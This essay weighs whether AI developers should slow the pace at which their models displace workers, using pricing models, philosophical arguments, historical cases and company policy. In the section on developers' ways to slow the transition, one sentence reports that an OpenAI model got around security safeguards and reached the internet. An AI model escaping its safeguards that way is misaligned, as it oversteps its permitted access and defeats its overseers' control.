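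This division seems roughly right for helping displaced workers, since the adopter knows who needs help and usually saves enough to pay for it. It works less well for pace. Each insurer can treat its own clerks considerately and still contribute to there being too many applicants for the same jobs, because no insurer can see how many people the others are about to dismiss. A developer that sells to hundreds of insurers may have a better idea of the total.

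### What would Friedman and Young say?

The economist Milton Friedman would have rejected the idea that developers have a duty to slow the displacement of workers. In a 1970 essay, *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, he argued that executives work for the shareholders and should make as much money for them as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom. If a chief executive delayed a model by six months to protect clerks' jobs, at a cost of $500 million, then by Friedman's reasoning the executive would in effect have taxed the shareholders to fund a cause of the executive's choosing, and should have used personal money instead.

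Friedman allowed that owners might set up a corporation for some purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. Their directors have to balance profit against a stated public purpose, so investors can't easily complain that they never agreed to sacrifice any profit. But Friedman also made a political argument, that raising and spending money for social ends is the job of elected governments, and this applies whatever the shareholders agreed to.

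The political philosopher Iris Marion Young judged responsibility by people's part in a system rather than by whom they work for. Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* presents her argument that shoppers are partly responsible for conditions in the sweatshops that make their clothes. She held this even though shoppers are far from the factories, and the contractors and local governments seem more obviously responsible.

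In her social connection model, people who contribute to an unjust system through their ordinary actions share a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. They meet this responsibility mainly by acting together.

The model covers injustice, not every loss. A clerk who finds a similar job within two months has suffered a setback. If AI left hundreds of thousands of clerks with no decent way to earn a living, while the owners of AI companies grew rich, Young's model would apply much more clearly. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), which came out after her death, she offered four considerations for working out what somebody should do:

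- Power: how much they can influence the system.
- Privilege: how much they benefit from it.
- Interest: how much reason they have to want it to change.
- Collective ability: whether they can act through groups that already exist.

A developer of leading models has a lot of power, since its releases and prices affect thousands of employers. It is also privileged, because it earns money from each sale. Its interest is mostly in speed, although a public backlash could give it a reason to slow down. Its collective ability is mixed, because there are few leading developers and they already talk to each other, but competition law limits what they can agree on prices and release dates.

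An employer that adopts AI has great power over its own staff's jobs but very little over the national total. An insurer with 100 of the country's 100,000 clerks, for example, controls 0.1% of those jobs. The insurer benefits as long as it keeps the wages it saves, though competition may eventually pass those savings to customers. It has some interest in a slower change, because it may need experienced staff if the software performs worse than expected. Employers can also act together through trade associations and agreements with unions, which are much stronger in some countries than in others.

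A government can bind every employer within its borders, which gives it more power over pace than any single company, but that power stops at the border. The Philippine government can regulate call centres in Manila, but it can't decide when a company in San Francisco releases a model that does their work. Governments benefit less directly than companies do, through taxes on a richer economy. Their interests are divided, since displaced workers and people who want cheaper services both vote. They clearly have the most collective ability, because they exist to act for large groups.

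Young's approach therefore gives governments the largest role in controlling the pace, but developers also have a substantial one. She gave no formula for weighing the four considerations, so someone who considered privilege the most important might put developers first.

Sharing responsibility so widely also makes it easy to avoid. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which many actors share a responsibility and none acts on it. Young was reluctant to blame people for failing to act. In her foreword to Young's book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep ignoring a responsibility eventually deserve blame. If Nussbaum is right, a developer that ignored the problem for years would also become responsible in the backward-looking sense.

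### Should a few companies decide how fast everyone's economy changes?

Friedman's political argument leads to a serious objection to a developer's duty to pace displacement. If the few companies that build the most capable models deliberately slowed it, they would be making economic policy for billions of people who never elected them and can't vote them out.

People have conflicting interests in how fast AI displaces workers. A six-month delay might keep 10,000 clerks in work while two million policyholders pay more for insurance. Engineers and executives have no special expertise in weighing these interests. Legislators may not either, but they have to debate the question in public, and people who lose out can vote against them at the next election.

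A company would also be tempted to choose a pace that suited its own interests. It might hold back a tool that threatens lawyers, who can sue and lobby, while selling one that replaces call-centre workers in another country. It might say it was delaying a product to protect workers when the real reason was a shortage of computing power.

Even if a company chose well, workers would still depend on its goodwill. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if somebody powerful can interfere in their lives at will, however kindly that person behaves. Clerks who keep their jobs because one chief executive is generous could lose them when a less generous one takes over.

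The main reply is that releasing models at full speed is also a decision about pace. Suppose a developer brings a release forward from September to March, and clerks lose their jobs six months earlier. Nobody elected the developer to make that choice either. It has still put some people's interests ahead of others', probably chosen the date that suits it best, and left the clerks dependent on its decision. The objection therefore counts against the developer's power over the pace, whether it speeds up or slows down.

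Friedman's defenders could answer that a company that only sells what customers want isn't steering anyone. A baker who bakes as much bread as she can sell doesn't set the city's bread price. Customers decide how much to buy, and the law allows anyone to sell it to them.

This is a good answer when there are many bakers, but it is less convincing when one company's release date determines when thousands of employers can first automate a job. The buyers also have little reason to consider the clerks, whose wages are part of what they hope to save. And a law that allows companies to sell software is weak evidence that voters approve of replacing a whole occupation within a year, since legislators probably never considered that possibility.

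A developer can delay its own model without claiming a right to decide how fast the whole economy changes. Similarly, a driver has no authority to set the speed limit but still has to choose a speed. Even where no limit is posted, the driver shouldn't go past a school as fast as the car can.

The objection does limit how a developer should slow down. The developer should announce the delay, explain it and say when it will end, so that others can criticise the decision. It shouldn't decide in private which occupations to favour, and if a legislature sets a different pace, the developer should follow it. Public rules would be more legitimate than even a well-explained private delay, although they take longer to introduce.

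A developer that thinks governments should decide the pace also has to let them decide. One participant in the Delphi study wrote that AI firms should count as "far more responsible than they otherwise would be" if they undermine regulation, for instance through lobbying.

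## How could a developer slow the transition, and what would it cost?

A developer that wanted to slow displacement would have four main ways to do it:

- Price: it could charge more, so that fewer employers save money by replacing staff.
- Timing: it could release a model later, or sell it to a few customers or industries first.
- Permitted uses: its terms could forbid certain work, such as settling insurance claims without a clerk, until a set date.
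- Design: it could build products that help clerks do their work, not products that do the work alone.

Developers have recently shown that they can control timing. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. (Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.) *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a leading model before using it in research on more capable ones. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI had delayed training in September, after one of its models got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Both companies have acknowledged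 that slowing down puts them at a disadvantage against competitors.

Some developers have held models back for months for safety and security reasons, so they can't say that it is impossible to do the same to protect jobs.

It is less clear how much such a delay would help workers, because older models stay on sale and many employers are still learning to use them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that coding assistants took one to four years to become widespread among software developers. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise or money to adopt AI quickly. If an insurer needs three years to install a model it can already buy, delaying the next model by two months does little to help its clerks.

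Delaying a model also delays all its uses, including those that threaten nobody's job. A phased release by industry would be more precise. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) proposes that governments require this in industries where rapid displacement could endanger the wider economy, such as financial services, healthcare administration and legal services, while AI spreads freely elsewhere. A developer could write similar limits into its contracts but would struggle to enforce them, because an insurer that buys a model to answer emails could easily use it to settle claims as well.

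### Slowing a technology and steering it

A developer can slow the transition by releasing the same product later, or steer it by building a different product. To steer, it could release a product on schedule but design it to guide clerks through difficult claims instead of replacing them.

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) models which innovations are best for workers. The answer depends on whether an innovation makes labour more useful, how well off the affected workers are, and how much of the product's income goes to labour. Korinek gives examples in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*. Self-driving vehicles could eliminate millions of driving jobs and offer the drivers little in return. Augmented-reality devices could show less-skilled workers how to do complex tasks step by step.

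Products that assist workers can also displace some of them. Suppose an insurer pays 100 clerks $50,000 each to handle a fixed number of claims. If an assistant lets each clerk work 25% faster, 80 clerks can do the work of 100. The insurer would pay up to $1 million a year for the assistant, and up to $5 million for software that replaces all the clerks. A developer that sold only the assistant might give up four-fifths of its possible revenue, and 20 clerks could still lose their jobs. Korinek therefore also looks at how much demand grows when a service gets cheaper, the effect that Amodei thought might protect lawyers. Growth in demand would protect claims clerks less, because people don't have more car accidents when claims are cheaper to process.

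Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering is more valuable where social safety nets work badly. It also becomes more valuable as technology reduces the value of labour, but only up to a point. Beyond that, they favour redistributing more income and steering technology towards whatever improves people's lives, whether or not it makes their labour more productive. If AI could do almost any job more cheaply than a person, a tool that made clerks 25% faster wouldn't save their jobs for long. Korinek still thinks steering would allow more time to set up other ways of sharing income.

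Much of this advice is for governments, which could tax labour less or judge research grants partly by their effects on jobs. But Korinek also thinks many developers would choose differently if they knew how their design decisions affect workers. Klinova and Bell, in *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, want regulators to make AI companies measure and disclose how many jobs they create, eliminate, improve or make worse. They expect this to push companies to set targets for protecting good jobs and change planned products to meet those targets. They object most to software that cuts wage bills without making the economy much more productive, because such software creates little extra wealth to share with the people it displaces.

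Anthropic's stated plans for steering are vaguer. In January, Amodei suggested that AI companies could nudge business customers towards doing more with the same staff, and added that Anthropic was "actively thinking about this", according to Fortune.

### How would a firm that cared about workers set its prices?

Price is the easiest of the four methods to study, because economists already have a formula for it. In *Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo extended the formula to firms that care about more than profit. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have released advanced models cautiously, partly to give the labour market time to adjust.

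Restrepo sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the paper's title page discloses. Korinek was among the ten economists Anthropic named when it set up the council to advise it on AI's effects on jobs and growth, according to Hendrick (2025), in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council*. Anthropic has since announced that Korinek is joining its economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia. *Price of Intelligence* is only partly convenient for Anthropic, because it opposes special taxes on AI but also calls for a powerful developer to give up some of its profit.

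The starting point is Lerner's rule, which gives the most profitable price for a firm that can choose its own price:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

P is the price and MC is the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 4, the gap between price and marginal cost should be a quarter of the price, so a product that costs $75 to supply should sell for $100. The markup is then 33%, because economists calculate it as a share of the cost ($25 / $75) rather than the price.

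Lehr and Restrepo replace the 1 with a number, M, that reflects what else the firm wants:

(P − MC) / P = M / ε, where M = 1 − μ + D + S

- The 1 stands for profit. If the firm cares about nothing else, the other terms are zero and this is Lerner's rule again.
- μ is the weight the firm gives to everybody's welfare. At 0.5, the firm would give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the whole economy. This lowers the price, because a high price turns away customers who would have paid more than the product costs to supply.
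- D is for distribution, and equals μ times the sum of g × n / q over all households. Here g is how much more or less than average the firm values an extra dollar for a household, n is how much labour that household supplies in the affected occupation, and q is how much of the work AI does. D raises the price if AI competes with poor households and lowers it if AI competes with rich ones.
- S is for stability, and equals λ times the sum of n / (w × q) over the households whose pay has fallen. Here w is a household's pay before AI, and λ is how strongly the firm wants to avoid cutting people's pay. S always raises the price. Dividing by w makes a $10,000 loss count for more if it falls on a cashier than on an economist.

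D and S both shrink as AI does more of the work (q rises) and as workers leave the occupation (n falls). A firm that cares about stability therefore has the strongest reason to charge a high price at the beginning.

Lehr and Restrepo quantified this separately for 525 American occupations, supposing in each case that one firm had an AI that could do the whole job at half the cost of a worker. They assumed that 4% of the workers would move to other occupations each year, in line with their estimates in *Optimal Gradualism*, and that a 1% fall in the price of an occupation's work would raise demand for it by about 3%. They deliberately chose a high estimate of what AI can do. At a standard markup, halving the cost of labour would raise output per worker about 2.4 times, whereas experiments had found a doubling for writing tasks and a 15% rise in customer service.

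A firm that cared only about profit would start with a markup of about 32%. If it gave everyone's welfare a weight of 0.5, its markup would be about 15%. If it also gave stability a weight of 0.5, it would set a markup of 33% on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and 15% on AI that replaces the highest-paid. Even this firm would charge only slightly more than the most profitable price to protect cashiers, and it would charge much less than that price for AI that competes with economists.

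In the study, only a firm that values profit and stability but gives no weight to the benefits of cheaper AI would charge well above the most profitable price. That firm too would return to ordinary profit-seeking once workers had moved on.

### What happens to the clerks' pay?

As in *Optimal Gradualism*, a clerk's pay falls to the price of the AI that can do her work. Suppose clerks earned $50,000 a year before AI, and the AI costs $25,000 a year to run. A 32% markup gives a price of $33,000, and the clerk's pay falls by 34%. A 15% markup gives a price of $28,750, and it falls by about 42%. Before any clerks leave, the paper's demand equation links the price to the amount of work that customers buy:

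new price / old wage = (new amount of work / old amount)^(−1/3)

If the price falls to 66% of the old wage, customers buy 1 / 0.66³, or about 3.5 times as much clerical work as before. If it falls to 57.5%, they buy about 5.3 times as much. For an occupation with 1,000 clerks, the yearly results would be:

| | Developer wants only profit | Developer also values total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a year's clerical work | $33,000 | $28,750 |
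| Work done by AI | As much as 2,480 clerks | As much as 4,260 clerks |
| Gain to customers | $32.4 million | $50.6 million |
| Developer's profit, before the cost of training | $19.8 million | $16.0 million |
| Loss to clerks | $17.0 million | $21.3 million |
| Total gain | $35.2 million | $45.3 million |

The kinder developer charges a lower price, which costs the clerks another $4.3 million a year and reduces its own profit by $3.8 million, but saves customers another $18.2 million.

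A developer without close competitors already slows adoption for selfish reasons. It could sell more AI at $28,750, but it would have to offer that price to everyone, including customers who would have paid $33,000. So it keeps the price up and sells less. The higher price protects clerks, who would earn only $25,000 if the AI sold at cost, but customers pay more than $4 extra for every dollar the clerks keep.

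If the developer went further and raised its price from $33,000 to $34,000, the clerks would together gain $1 million a year. Customers would lose about $3.3 million, while the developer's profit would drop by only $200,000, or 1%. Near the most profitable price, a small increase hardly affects profit, because the extra earned on each unit nearly makes up for the lost sales. Customers would therefore bear most of the cost of protecting workers this way.

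This is why Lehr and Restrepo disagree with proposals to tax AI to help workers, although they recommended a temporary tax in *Optimal Gradualism*. In that model, many competing firms sell the new technology close to cost, so a small tax does little damage. When one firm already charges too much, a tax raises the price further. They calculate that a government that valued welfare and stability equally would want a markup of at most 7%, on AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers, and eventually no markup.

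The advantage of a developer that values total welfare as well as profit lasts longer than the clerks' losses. As clerks leave, a developer that wants only profit faces less competition from them and raises its markup to 50%. Customers then pay $37,500 for a year's clerical work, and few clerks are left to benefit from the higher price. A developer that also values total welfare would eventually charge $30,000, a markup of 20%.

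### Does it matter whether the workers are poor?

Concern for the poor hardly changes the best price for AI that replaces low-paid workers. Cashiering is among the lowest-paid 5% of occupations, but cashiers' households range from the bottom of the income distribution to about the 70th percentile, and the average is the 42nd. Many cashiers live with someone who earns more, and many of the poorest households have nobody in work. Protecting cashiers' wages is therefore an ineffective way to help the poorest people. Even if the developer gave reducing inequality ten times the weight that the American tax system seems to imply, it would raise its markup on AI that replaces low-paid workers by only about one percentage point.

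Concern about inequality affects a developer's pricing more when its AI does highly paid jobs. The average economist lives in a household at the 90th percentile, so cheaper AI economists would mostly take income from rich households and lower prices for everyone else. The developer that cared ten times as much would halve its markup on AI that does the best-paid jobs.

Lehr and Restrepo also conclude that a developer should worry less about workers as its AI gets cheaper. They repeated the calculation for an AI that costs only 20% as much as labour. By their equations, a developer seeking only profit would then cut clerks' pay by about 70%. But AI would do so much of the work that the benefits of a slightly lower price would far outweigh the further harm to clerks.

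This result depends on the stability term counting every percentage point of lost pay as equally bad, an assumption many people would reject. A clerk whose pay has already fallen from $50,000 to $20,000 would probably suffer more from losing the next $1,000 than from losing the first. A developer that took this into account would have a stronger reason to be cautious about very cheap AI. Like *Optimal Gradualism*, the model also leaves out unemployment.

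### Why do competition and safety nets change the answer?

The argument for a lower price depends on the price being too high. If several developers sell similar AI, competition has already lowered it. The extended model divides the profit part of M by the number of competing firms. With five identical developers that care only about profit, the markup would be about 6%. A year's clerical work would cost $26,500, and the clerks' pay would fall by 47%, more than if the only developer were kind.

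Customers would gain little from an even lower price, so a developer that cared about workers would have more reason to raise its price than to lower it. But competition also makes raising the price much harder, because customers could buy from the other four developers.

A weak safety net also strengthens the case for a higher price. If taxes and benefits replace part of a clerk's lost wages, the developer has less reason to protect her wage, and if they replaced all of them, the developer would have no reason to. A developer might therefore have good reason to cut its prices in Denmark, where unemployment benefits are generous, but not in the United States. Like Korinek and Stiglitz, *Price of Intelligence* finds that a developer's choices matter more when governments do less.

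Some AI does things no worker could do, such as designing new proteins for medical laboratories. Lehr and Restrepo conclude that a socially minded firm should sell such products close to cost from the beginning, because they displace nobody.

### Who pays for a delay?

If the developer in the example held its software back for a year, the clerks would keep $17 million in wages, but customers would miss $32.4 million in savings and the developer would miss $19.8 million in profit. Some of those customers could not have bought the service at the old price. For a tenant who can't afford a lawyer or a paralegal, the alternative to an AI may be facing eviction without any legal advice. People like her don't know they are waiting for a product, so they are much less likely than workers in a threatened profession to complain about a delay.

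Patients have more to lose from a delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that medical AI that is as accurate as human experts in research settings often takes another three to five years to come into wide use, because regulators have to approve it, hospitals have to install it, and doctors have to learn to use it. If a hospital can't begin that process until the model is on sale, a developer's delay makes patients wait longer.

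If a diagnostic tool would save 2,000 lives a year, delaying its release by six months would result in about 1,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Nobody can compensate a patient who dies during the delay, but better support for displaced workers might prevent some of the deaths that follow job loss.

This is a very good reason not to delay the diagnostic tool, but a much weaker reason not to delay insurance claims software. A developer could release medical products as soon as they are safe, sell them close to cost, and introduce claims software in stages. The two are harder to separate when the same general-purpose model does both jobs, but the developer could still set different terms for hospitals and insurers.

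### Mechanize's case for automating everything

The founders of Mechanize, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, think medicine will advance much faster if AI takes over work throughout the economy. Fortune reported that all three had worked for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, before starting the company. In October 2025 they published two essays that together make the most complete case for a fast transition.

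*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that developers can't really choose between assisting workers and replacing them, because inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and rival claims to the telephone reached the US patent office on the same day.

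They accept that societies have restricted some technologies, but think this works only when people have good alternatives. Countries could limit nuclear power because they could burn coal or gas instead, but found it much harder to limit nuclear weapons, which nothing else could match.

The founders also argue that AI that replaces workers will be hard to match. Someone who cleans with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a company could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They therefore expect full automation sooner or later. They think we should hurry because they also expect it to bring enormous wealth and cures that could greatly extend billions of lives.

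Their argument about inevitability doesn't support this conclusion. They concede that people can delay a technology, and a duty to control the pace of automation would require only delay. It would also be odd if one startup could bring full automation forward but a leading developer could not delay it. Their stronger point is that if one developer waits, another may go first, though this rests on competition between developers rather than on inevitability.

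In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago also doubts that technology follows a fixed path. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Solar power was too expensive to compete with coal until governments and investors paid to develop it and producers learned to make it cheaply. Drago thinks AI that assists people could follow the same course as solar, because many individuals would pay for tools that keep them employable. But he believes developers have to start soon, while those people still have wages to spend.

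Drago has a commercial interest in this view because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI for individual users. Mechanize has a commercial interest too, and both essays by its founders end by advertising jobs for software engineers. The example of solar power supports Drago only up to a point. Solar panels had to produce the same electricity as coal plants for less money. It is harder to build an assistant that keeps a worker useful even when another product can do the work without her.

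### Who would share in the wealth?

Asked whether it was ethical to automate all labour, Barnett said that if society became much wealthier, this "just outweighs the downsides of people losing their jobs", according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud*. Like the Kaldor-Hicks test, his answer leaves open whether anyone would compensate the displaced workers.

The founders' second essay, *Life after work* (2025), tries to answer this. They accept that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps to less than people need to live on. But they expect most people to be much better off, because they would have income from investments, property and government benefits. They compare this future with Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. AI would take the migrants' place, and all humans would live like the citizens.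 They estimate that if the American economy grew tenfold and tax revenue grew with it, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

They admit that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might be very poor, "and perhaps even starve". They think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because these countries have spent a growing share of their income on social programmes for a hundred years.

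Tax revenue would not grow tenfold by itself if wages collapsed, because the American government now collects much of its revenue from wages. Congress would have to tax profits or property far more heavily, and their owners would have good reason to resist.

Drago adds that governments may have less reason to look after people whose work they no longer need. Qatar is unusually generous, and in many other oil-dependent countries, rulers have kept most of the money for themselves. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett warned that people might eventually lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, in which case advanced AI might do more harm than good. He also put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence within twenty years at about one in three. That wouldn't necessarily mean mass starvation, because people can have other income, but many people's lives could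 depend on benefits that no legislature has yet passed.

The founders' own historical examples are also more reassuring if change is slow. Machines reduced the need for child labour over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, while countries built schools and wrote new laws. Welfare states took about as long to grow. If AI displaced most workers within ten years, governments would have to make changes of that size in a small fraction of the time.

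The losses would also come before many of the gains. Each clerk in the earlier example would lose $17,000 a year from the start, and a drug that researchers might discover ten years later wouldn't help her pay her rent.

Compensation could make a fast change much fairer. If the developer charged $33,000 and gave the clerks $17 million of its $19.8 million profit, the clerks would lose nothing, but the developer might not be able to pay for training the model. At the lower price, its profit would not cover the clerks' losses, so customers or taxpayers would have to contribute. The 3% token tax that Amodei suggested would raise only about $2.5 million from this product at the higher price, about a seventh of the clerks' losses.

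Any scheme of this kind also has to reach the people who lose their jobs. A call-centre worker in Manila might lose her job to a model developed in San Francisco, while American customers get lower prices and the American government collects the tax. She is not a citizen of a high-income democracy, and the founders of Mechanize do not explain who would pay her.

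## Does the duty survive if rivals would go ahead anyway?

A developer that holds a product back may lose its customers to a rival. Anthropic (2026) made this argument in its *Economic Policy Framework*, a set of proposals for the US government published in June, which says that "any firm that slows down alone simply cedes the market" to firms that don't. If so, the insurance clerks would lose their jobs just as soon to another company's software.

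People use the same excuse for much worse things than selling software. In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the research is bad, but correctly says that it will go ahead anyway. Philosophers often call this the replaceability argument.

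Glover distinguished the excuse that someone else would do it anyway from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter. To test the second, he imagined 100 armed bandits who raid a village where 100 people are about to eat lunch. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's bowl of beans. A week later, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go hungry again. Glover thought each bandit was responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that supplies 1% of the AI that insurers use is responsible for its share of the lost jobs, even if no clerk could notice its effect.

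The bean example doesn't rebut a developer's claim that a rival would make all the sales it gave up. If another bandit would take whatever one of the hundred left behind, the villagers would gain nothing from that one staying home. Someone might still refuse to join in. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might rule the world, but not through him.

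This principle is most convincing for serious wrongs. A hired killer is still a murderer even if someone else would have killed the victim anyway. But on Mill's and Thomson's accounts, selling a better tool wrongs nobody, and the main reason to slow down is to give the clerks time to retrain, retire or move. A delay gives them no extra time if rivals would displace them just as soon, so replaceability is a better excuse for the developer than for the weapons scientist.

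### How much time can a leading developer buy?

Suppose one developer could start selling insurance claims software in January, and its nearest rival will have an equally good product in July. Insurers will spend $10 million a month on this software. Once both products are on sale, each developer will get half the market.

| Leader starts selling in | Insurers can first buy the software in | Sales the leader gives up in the first year |
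|---|---|---|
| January | January | None |
| July | July | $60 million |
| The following January | July | $90 million |

If the leader waits six months, it gives up $60 million and the clerks gain six months. Waiting another six months loses it $30 million more but gains the clerks almost nothing, because insurers can by then buy from the rival.

The rival therefore gives the leader a good reason not to wait a year, but the leader could still wait six months and has no excuse for refusing. If the leader has a duty to pace the displacement, competition limits that duty to the length of its lead. A developer that is level with four competitors has no lead, so waiting alone would hardly delay the clerks' displacement.

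Companies usually keep their release dates secret, so a leading developer that expects no competition until July might find a rival selling in March. It could therefore promise to wait until July or until somebody else sells a comparable product, whichever comes first. That way, it would bear the cost of the delay only while the delay was helping someone.

The delay could also give workers more time than the length of the lead suggests, because rivals may hurry when they see a product selling well and might slow down if the leader holds back. But insurers that sign long contracts with the rival may never come back, and the leader would then lose far more than $90 million. It would also have no lead to use when the next product threatened a different group of workers.

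Rivals' plans to go ahead anyway are a poor excuse for a developer to breach its other duties. Those plans don't prevent it from publishing an honest forecast, or from charging insurers a flat fee instead of a share of the wages the insurers save. They also don't excuse it from helping the people it displaces. If the developer makes $30 million in sales that a rival would otherwise have made, it still has the money and could spend some of it on the clerks. Competition only limits how much it can give, because a developer that earns almost no profit has little to spend.

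The excuse also depends on rivals that may be making it too. Four developers could each say truthfully that they would slow down but the other three won't, while all four keep selling at full speed. Each would then have a reason to find out whether the others would accept a common rule.

### What did Norbert Wiener do?

Norbert Wiener, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), faced this problem in 1949. After the atomic bombings of Japan, he had argued that technologists are personally responsible for how their work is used. Links' *The socialism of Norbert Wiener* describes this view as unusual among technologists at the time.

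On 13 August 1949, Norbert Wiener wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers, that a leading industrial company had asked him whether it should start making automatic control systems (Wiener, 1949, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*). He knew he would recommend building a small, cheap, fast computer that used readings from thermometers and light sensors to control machinery. Manufacturers could mass-produce the computer and adapt it to many kinds of work, and he had no doubt it would lead to "the factory without employees".

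Wiener expected the resulting unemployment to be disastrous. He guessed that a crisis would come within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made factories replace workers who had joined the military. He turned the company down, writing that he did not want to be personally responsible. His refusal was close to the Solzhenitsyn principle, but he didn't think refusing was enough, because the ideas were "very much in the air" and somebody else would soon suggest them to the company.

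Wiener therefore offered to help the union for free, whether it chose to take part in producing the machines and use the profits to benefit workers, or to try to suppress the ideas completely. If Reuther wasn't interested, Wiener would probably look for an employer with a decent labour policy and give it the ideas, although he knew of none that was both honest enough and strong enough to keep control of them.

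Wiener and Reuther corresponded until 1952, according to the Reuther Library's *Norbert Wiener Papers* (2009). But *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener's approaches to union leaders never produced the joint planning he wanted. More than a million American factory workers later lost their jobs in the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union.

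Wiener was right that refusing wouldn't stop automation, but his forecast of mass unemployment was wrong, at least on the dates he gave. The Korean War began ten months after his letter, and American unemployment fell to about 3% and stayed well below 1930s levels for the next twenty years. Some of Wiener's defenders reply that he was mainly worried about machines that replace human judgment, which took much longer to arrive.

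This is why the choice he offered Reuther matters. If the union had managed to suppress the machines, everyone would have gone without cheaper goods for decades to prevent a crisis that wasn't coming. If it had owned some of the machines, its members would have shared in the profits whether or not his forecast was right. An inventor who is unsure of a forecast has good reason to prefer a response that does little damage if the forecast is wrong.

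### Can developers agree to slow down together?

Wiener thought someone who cannot prevent a harm alone should look for people who can. For a developer today, that would mostly mean asking for rules that also bind its competitors.

Suppose two developers have claims software ready, and each expects to sell $30 million of it in the next six months. If one waits alone, it loses $30 million and the claims clerks gain nothing. If a law makes both wait, each still loses $30 million, but the clerks gain six months. A developer that says it would accept the loss if that helped anyone should support such a law. It can still oppose one that is badly drafted or that costs customers far more than it saves workers. But if it lobbies against every such law, it can no longer use its rivals as a reason for not waiting.

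The developers could act much sooner by making a private agreement, but in the United States this would probably be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and the standard example is an agreement to limit sales or keep prices up. Good intentions are not a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

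Courts have good reason to be strict about this, because an agreement to protect workers could look exactly like an ordinary cartel and be just as profitable. In the pricing example based on Lehr and Restrepo's model, five competing developers would charge $26,500 for a year's clerical work that costs $25,000 to supply. If they all agreed to charge $33,000, as a single developer would, clerks' pay would be $6,500 higher, and the developers' profit on each year of work would rise from $1,500 to $8,000.

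A public offer is risky too. In 2004, the chief executive of Valassis, an American printer of newspaper advertising inserts, told investors that it would stop cutting prices if its only big rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. A developer might face a similar accusation if it announced that it would delay its claims software if its competitors delayed theirs.

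But competitors can lobby together. In 1961, the Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not stop a group of railways from campaigning for laws that would hurt their trucking competitors. Developers could likewise jointly ask Congress to slow displacement, as long as the campaign was not a cover for a private deal. Antitrust law therefore gives developers a good excuse for not agreeing on a pace among themselves, but not for failing to ask for common rules.

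### What does Anthropic propose?

Anthropic's framework comes closest to such a request. It sorts policies into three tiers according to how high unemployment gets:

| Unemployment | Main help for workers | Measures that would slow displacement |
|---|---|---|
| About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, wage insurance, training grants | Tax credits for employers that keep staff and move them into different roles |
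| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for hard-hit industries, monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out | Government "regulations and incentives", with no details |
| Higher than ever before | Long-term income support, perhaps including a universal basic income or a public wealth fund | None |

The monthly payments in the middle tier would also go to people who have looked for a first job for some time without finding one. Wage insurance and retention credits would mostly not help this group.

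Anthropic's most important commitment on pace is in the introduction, where it writes that it "would support government regulations and incentives at the firm level" to manage the pace of displacement if disruption goes beyond what the economy can adapt to, as in the 10% tier. It says it is essential that these apply uniformly. But the detailed proposals for that tier consist of money and services for people who have already lost their jobs or can't find one. They don't include any way to slow displacement, such as a tax on automation or a limit on layoffs.

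A 10% unemployment threshold would also take effect very late. Since 1948, American unemployment has reached that level only in the early 1980s, for one month in 2009, and for a few months in 2020. A rise from the current 4% to 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people. Davis and von Wachter found that losing a job costs workers far more once unemployment passes 8%, so much of the extra harm would come before the slowdown began.

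Congress would add to the delay. Amodei wrote in June that passing a law may take several years, and that AI could be transformed in that time. A rule that takes effect at 10% unemployment would therefore have to be passed long before unemployment reached that level. Anthropic does want governments to design their responses in advance, and it wants a special unit to watch for early signs of trouble. It could make its promise much more useful by publishing a draft of the rule it would support and saying which signs, short of 10% unemployment, should trigger it.

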